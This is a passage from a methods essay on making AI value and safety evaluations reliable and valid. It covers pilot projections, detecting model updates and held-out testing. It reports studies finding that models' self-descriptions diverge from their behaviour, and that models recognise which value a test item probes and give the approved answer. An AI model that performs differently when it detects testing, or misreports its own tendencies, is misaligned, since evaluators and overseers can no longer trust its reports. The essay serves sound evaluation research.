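Groups of scenarios can differ too. In Messing's safety data, the variance between repeated verdicts was 0.001 for specialised advice and 0.033 for sex crimes. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* divides essays into three groups by how unpredictable their vocabulary is, and finds Φ values of 0.88, 0.87 and 0.84. Relative to the differences being measured, the last group has about 40% more error than the first, so it would need about 40% more scoring conditions to reach the same target if all its error shrinks as conditions are added. The paper also cites work by Wilson and colleagues in which most pupils needed two writing prompts per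 genre to reach a reliability of 0.90, while struggling writers needed four or five.

An evaluator who expects such differences should estimate the components separately for, say, contested and one-sided dilemmas. The pilot then needs enough scenarios of each kind.

### Changes after the pilot

Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Messing notes that the code for MT-Bench doesn't specify an exact version of the judge model, so the same name has referred to different versions over time. An update can make the projected error too large or too small, and can also shift the score.

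Repeating some of the pilot just before the main evaluation can reveal a model update. Suppose the agency reruns 40 scenarios with ten answers each, as in the pilot. With σ²(r) = 0.10, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2 × 0.10/400) = 2.2 points from chance alone, so a shift of more than about 4.4 points suggests that the model has changed. If it has, the agency needs new estimates for the new version.

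An evaluator can also enter the same model twice under different names. Anand did this by collecting two further sets of answers from each of twelve systems and treating each set as a separate system. Copies react to scenarios and templates in the same way, so if they answer the same prompts, their scores should differ only because of sampling. With one answer to each of the agency's 200 scenarios, the difference between copies should have a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If the agency runs one copy at the start of data collection and the other at the end, a much larger difference indicates an update or a fault.

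### Projecting far beyond the pilot

A projection from 30 scenarios to 400 assumes that the other 370 will differ from one another as much as the first 30 do. But as a set grows, writers and language models tend to produce variations on earlier scenarios instead of new ideas. Suppose the 400 scenarios form 100 families of four, and half of the scenario variance is shared within families. The scenario error variance is then 2.5 times the projected value. A random pilot of 30 would contain only about three pairs from the same family, too few to reveal the problem. Evaluators can record which idea each scenario came from and calculate the standard error from the family averages, which accounts for the similarity within families.

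Projections to thousands of scenarios are also weak because nearly all the remaining error comes from templates, whose variance components are often the least precisely estimated in the pilot.

Messing used 30 of the 150 items and three of the five prompts in the political data as a pilot to project the error of the full design. The projected variance was within 5.8% of the full estimate when judges compared answers in pairs, but 25.5% too low when they used a rating scale, because the pilot estimates of several minor variance components were zero. The pilot was part of the full data, so projections from a new pilot could be less accurate. Messing advises treating projections from a pilot of this size as accurate to within 20 to 30%. Planning a third more scenarios than the projection requires would compensate for a projected variance that is 25% too low, if the variance is inversely proportional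 to the number of scenarios.

### Simulations of violated assumptions

The calculations assume that effects are independent of one another and that wordings are interchangeable. Many intervals also assume normal distributions. Messing simulated 1,000 datasets for each of several ways in which these assumptions could fail:

| Condition | Average error in the projected variance |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | −0.9% |
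| Hard items are also more sensitive to wording | −2.0% |
| Prompts vary greatly in quality | −1.6% |
| Scores have more extreme values than a normal distribution | −7.2% |
| Wording matters more in some categories than in others | −2.3% |

All the projections were slightly too optimistic. The largest error would make a standard error only 3.7% too small.

Another simulation violated several assumptions at once by making ambiguous items more sensitive to both the prompt and the judge. The largest average error in any component was 8.8%, but that was in the version with no violation. The 95% intervals contained the true value 89 to 91% of the time in every version. Messing attributes the shortfall to having only 30 items, so the size of the pilot mattered more than the violated assumptions.

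These percentages are averages over many simulated pilots, and a single pilot can be much further off. The simulations also treat the models as fixed, so they don't test estimates of σ²(m) or the coefficients that depend on it. Besides the missing cells, refusals and extreme rates mentioned earlier, Messing lists nonlinear effects of temperature and trying several statistical models before choosing one as untested problems. Evaluators can avoid the last problem by choosing the statistical model before collecting data.

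Messing also checked the intervals on three real datasets, each with 45 combinations of prompt, temperature, and judge or tested model. Messing calculated a 95% interval from each combination alone and checked whether it contained the target, which was usually the average over all 45. Intervals based on the decision study contained the target 93% of the time in every dataset. Intervals from the usual shortcut contained it 93% of the time for MMLU, 80% for safety verdicts and 49% for political ratings. However, the variance components came from the same data as the averages.

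Messing left out a fourth dataset, in which the decision-study intervals contained the average only 31% of the time. In that dataset, one judge picked the first answer in 5 to 15% of comparisons and another in 55 to 71%. When judges disagree that much, their average isn't a useful target.

### Testing the projection on separate scenarios

An evaluator can test a projection by estimating the variance components from half of the scenarios and using them to predict how much scores will vary between sets drawn from the other half.

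1. Before looking at any scores, assign half of the scenarios at random to estimation, keeping families together.
2. Estimate the variance components from that half.
3. Divide the other half into sets of equal size, preferably with a different writer for each set.
4. Predict the variance of a model's average score between sets.
5. Compare the prediction with the observed variance.

Suppose the agency's first 100 scenarios give the components used earlier, and it divides the other 100 into ten sets of ten. With one answer per scenario, a model's score should have a variance of (0.06 + 0.02 + 0.10)/10 = 0.018 between sets. For the ranking, the agency subtracts each set's average over all models from each model's score, which lowers the predicted variance to (0.02 + 0.10)/10 = 0.012.

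With six models, the ranking comparison has 5 × 9 = 45 degrees of freedom. If the projection is right, the observed variance will usually be between 0.6 and 1.5 times the prediction. The comparison for the level of one model's score has nine degrees of freedom, so the range is wider, from 0.3 to 2.1 times the prediction. Two sets of 50 scenarios would be a weaker test, because even the ranking comparison would have only five degrees of freedom.

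How the evaluator forms the sets matters more than how many there are. Random sets from one pool will nearly always agree with the projection because they differ only by chance. Comparing sets from different writers can show that scenarios by one person have something in common. If the variance between writers' sets is twice the predicted value, the agency should calculate its standard error from the averages of those sets. The evaluator can test template effects only if the sets use different templates.

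Testing a projection on the same scenarios used to estimate it proves very little. *The Review Lottery* (2026), a study of noise in peer review at a machine learning conference, divided four reviews of each paper into two random pairs and counted how often the pairs would lead to different decisions. The observed rate was 0.296, and the fitted model predicted 0.294. The paper doesn't present this as independent validation, because a model fitted to the same reviews will reproduce their disagreement almost automatically.

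An evaluator with a large pool of templates or judges can compare the projection with results from many smaller subsets of it. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* does this with 24 automated scoring systems, built from six text encoders and four scoring methods. If the projection and the subset results disagree, the systems in the pool probably aren't interchangeable draws from a larger set.

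### Reliable scores that don't predict behaviour

An evaluation can pass every check so far and still measure the wrong thing. Those checks test whether scores are consistent across repetitions (reliability), not whether they support the conclusion the evaluator wants to draw (validity).

For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical AI behaviours, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five scales, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, and scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or more. Someone running a decision study on these answers would have concluded that the questionnaire needed no more items or repeats.

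Contreras then collected 2,500 open-ended responses from the same models, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 on average (interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the human ratings can't fully explain this. On the caution scale, the ratings were consistent enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.78, but the observed correlation was −0.14. With 25 models, the interval for that scale runs from −0.49 to 0.16, so a weak positive relationship is still possible. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

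Contreras also found that items asking about a tendency directly and items presenting a scenario ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. An evaluator who had treated item format as a random facet in the pilot would have found almost no between-model variance shared by the two formats. Including another format in the pilot can therefore expose some validity problems before the main evaluation.

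An evaluator who used only language-model judges might also have missed the gap. On a scale of how well models adapt to the user, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, so the judges' ratings alone could have made the scale look valid.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found a similar gap with questionnaires written for people. They gave eight open-weight models two questionnaires on values and two on personality. They also calculated the probability each model assigned to 520 prewritten replies to real users' questions, and used earlier ratings by people to link these replies to particular values and traits. Rankings from the two questionnaires on the same subject correlated at an average of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. Rankings from questionnaires correlated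 with those from reply probabilities at averages of only 0.11 to 0.31.

The shorter questionnaires are abridged versions of the longer ones, which favours agreement between them. Correlations over five personality traits are also very noisy. But the gap remained when Song and colleagues adjusted for reply length, and people's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with.

Song and colleagues argue that questionnaire items make their subject obvious, so a model can recognise the value being tested and give the approved answer each time. When they rewrote items to hide the subject, the models answered less consistently. An evaluator who selects items for high reliability may therefore favour the items whose subject is most obvious.

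A reliable score can even predict the opposite of how a model behaves. Jung and colleagues tested 17 models and found that scores on sexism and racism questionnaires correlated negatively with bias in the reference letters and housing recommendations the models wrote. Scenarios may be closer to real use than questionnaires, but they still need checking against behaviour.

With five models, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, so a small group can't establish validity this way. If the decision depends on a threshold, the agency can instead compare how often the model recommends the sure option in real calls and in the scenarios. It could take 100 real calls, have the model answer in prose, and ask people whether each reply recommends the sure option. If the rate is 55% on the calls and 76% on the scenarios, adding more scenarios won't close the gap.

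### What a report should disclose

In an audit of 628 papers, Anand found that fewer than one in four disclosed whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once. Messing's checklist begins with the exact prompts, the model's version and the number of repeats, and its most demanding level adds the variance components and the reasons for the design. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of whatever is being scored next to every reliability coefficient. Together with the problems described here, these recommendations suggest that a report on a value evaluation should include:

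- the decision, the intended claim, and which facets are random or fixed;
- the model's version and provider, the dates of testing, the system prompt and the temperature;
- who wrote the scenarios, how many they rejected, and which scenarios share an idea;
- the full text of every wording, who wrote it, and how the evaluator checked its meaning;
- the pilot's design and every variance component, with an interval or degrees of freedom;
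- the standard error or minimum detectable difference next to any coefficient, and the spread of the models;
- a separate confidence bound for each model judged against a threshold;
- the number of refusals and unreadable answers, and how the evaluator scored them;
- the judge's version, instructions and error rates against human labels;
- the result of the test on separate scenarios, and any evidence that links the scores to behaviour.

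The evaluator should also explain any component that is zero for technical reasons. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* gives the degrees of freedom for each component and notes that three components are zero because the researchers standardised the scores, so readers won't conclude that those sources of variation don't matter.

Most of this can go in an appendix, but the main result should include its standard error and limits. The developer might write: "The model chose the sure option in 87% of answers to 80 scenarios, each under five templates. When we generalize to other emergencies of this kind and other operators' prompts, the standard error is 3.7 points, with about 12 degrees of freedom, and the one-sided 95% lower bound is just above 80%. We have not compared these choices with the model's advice in real conversations."
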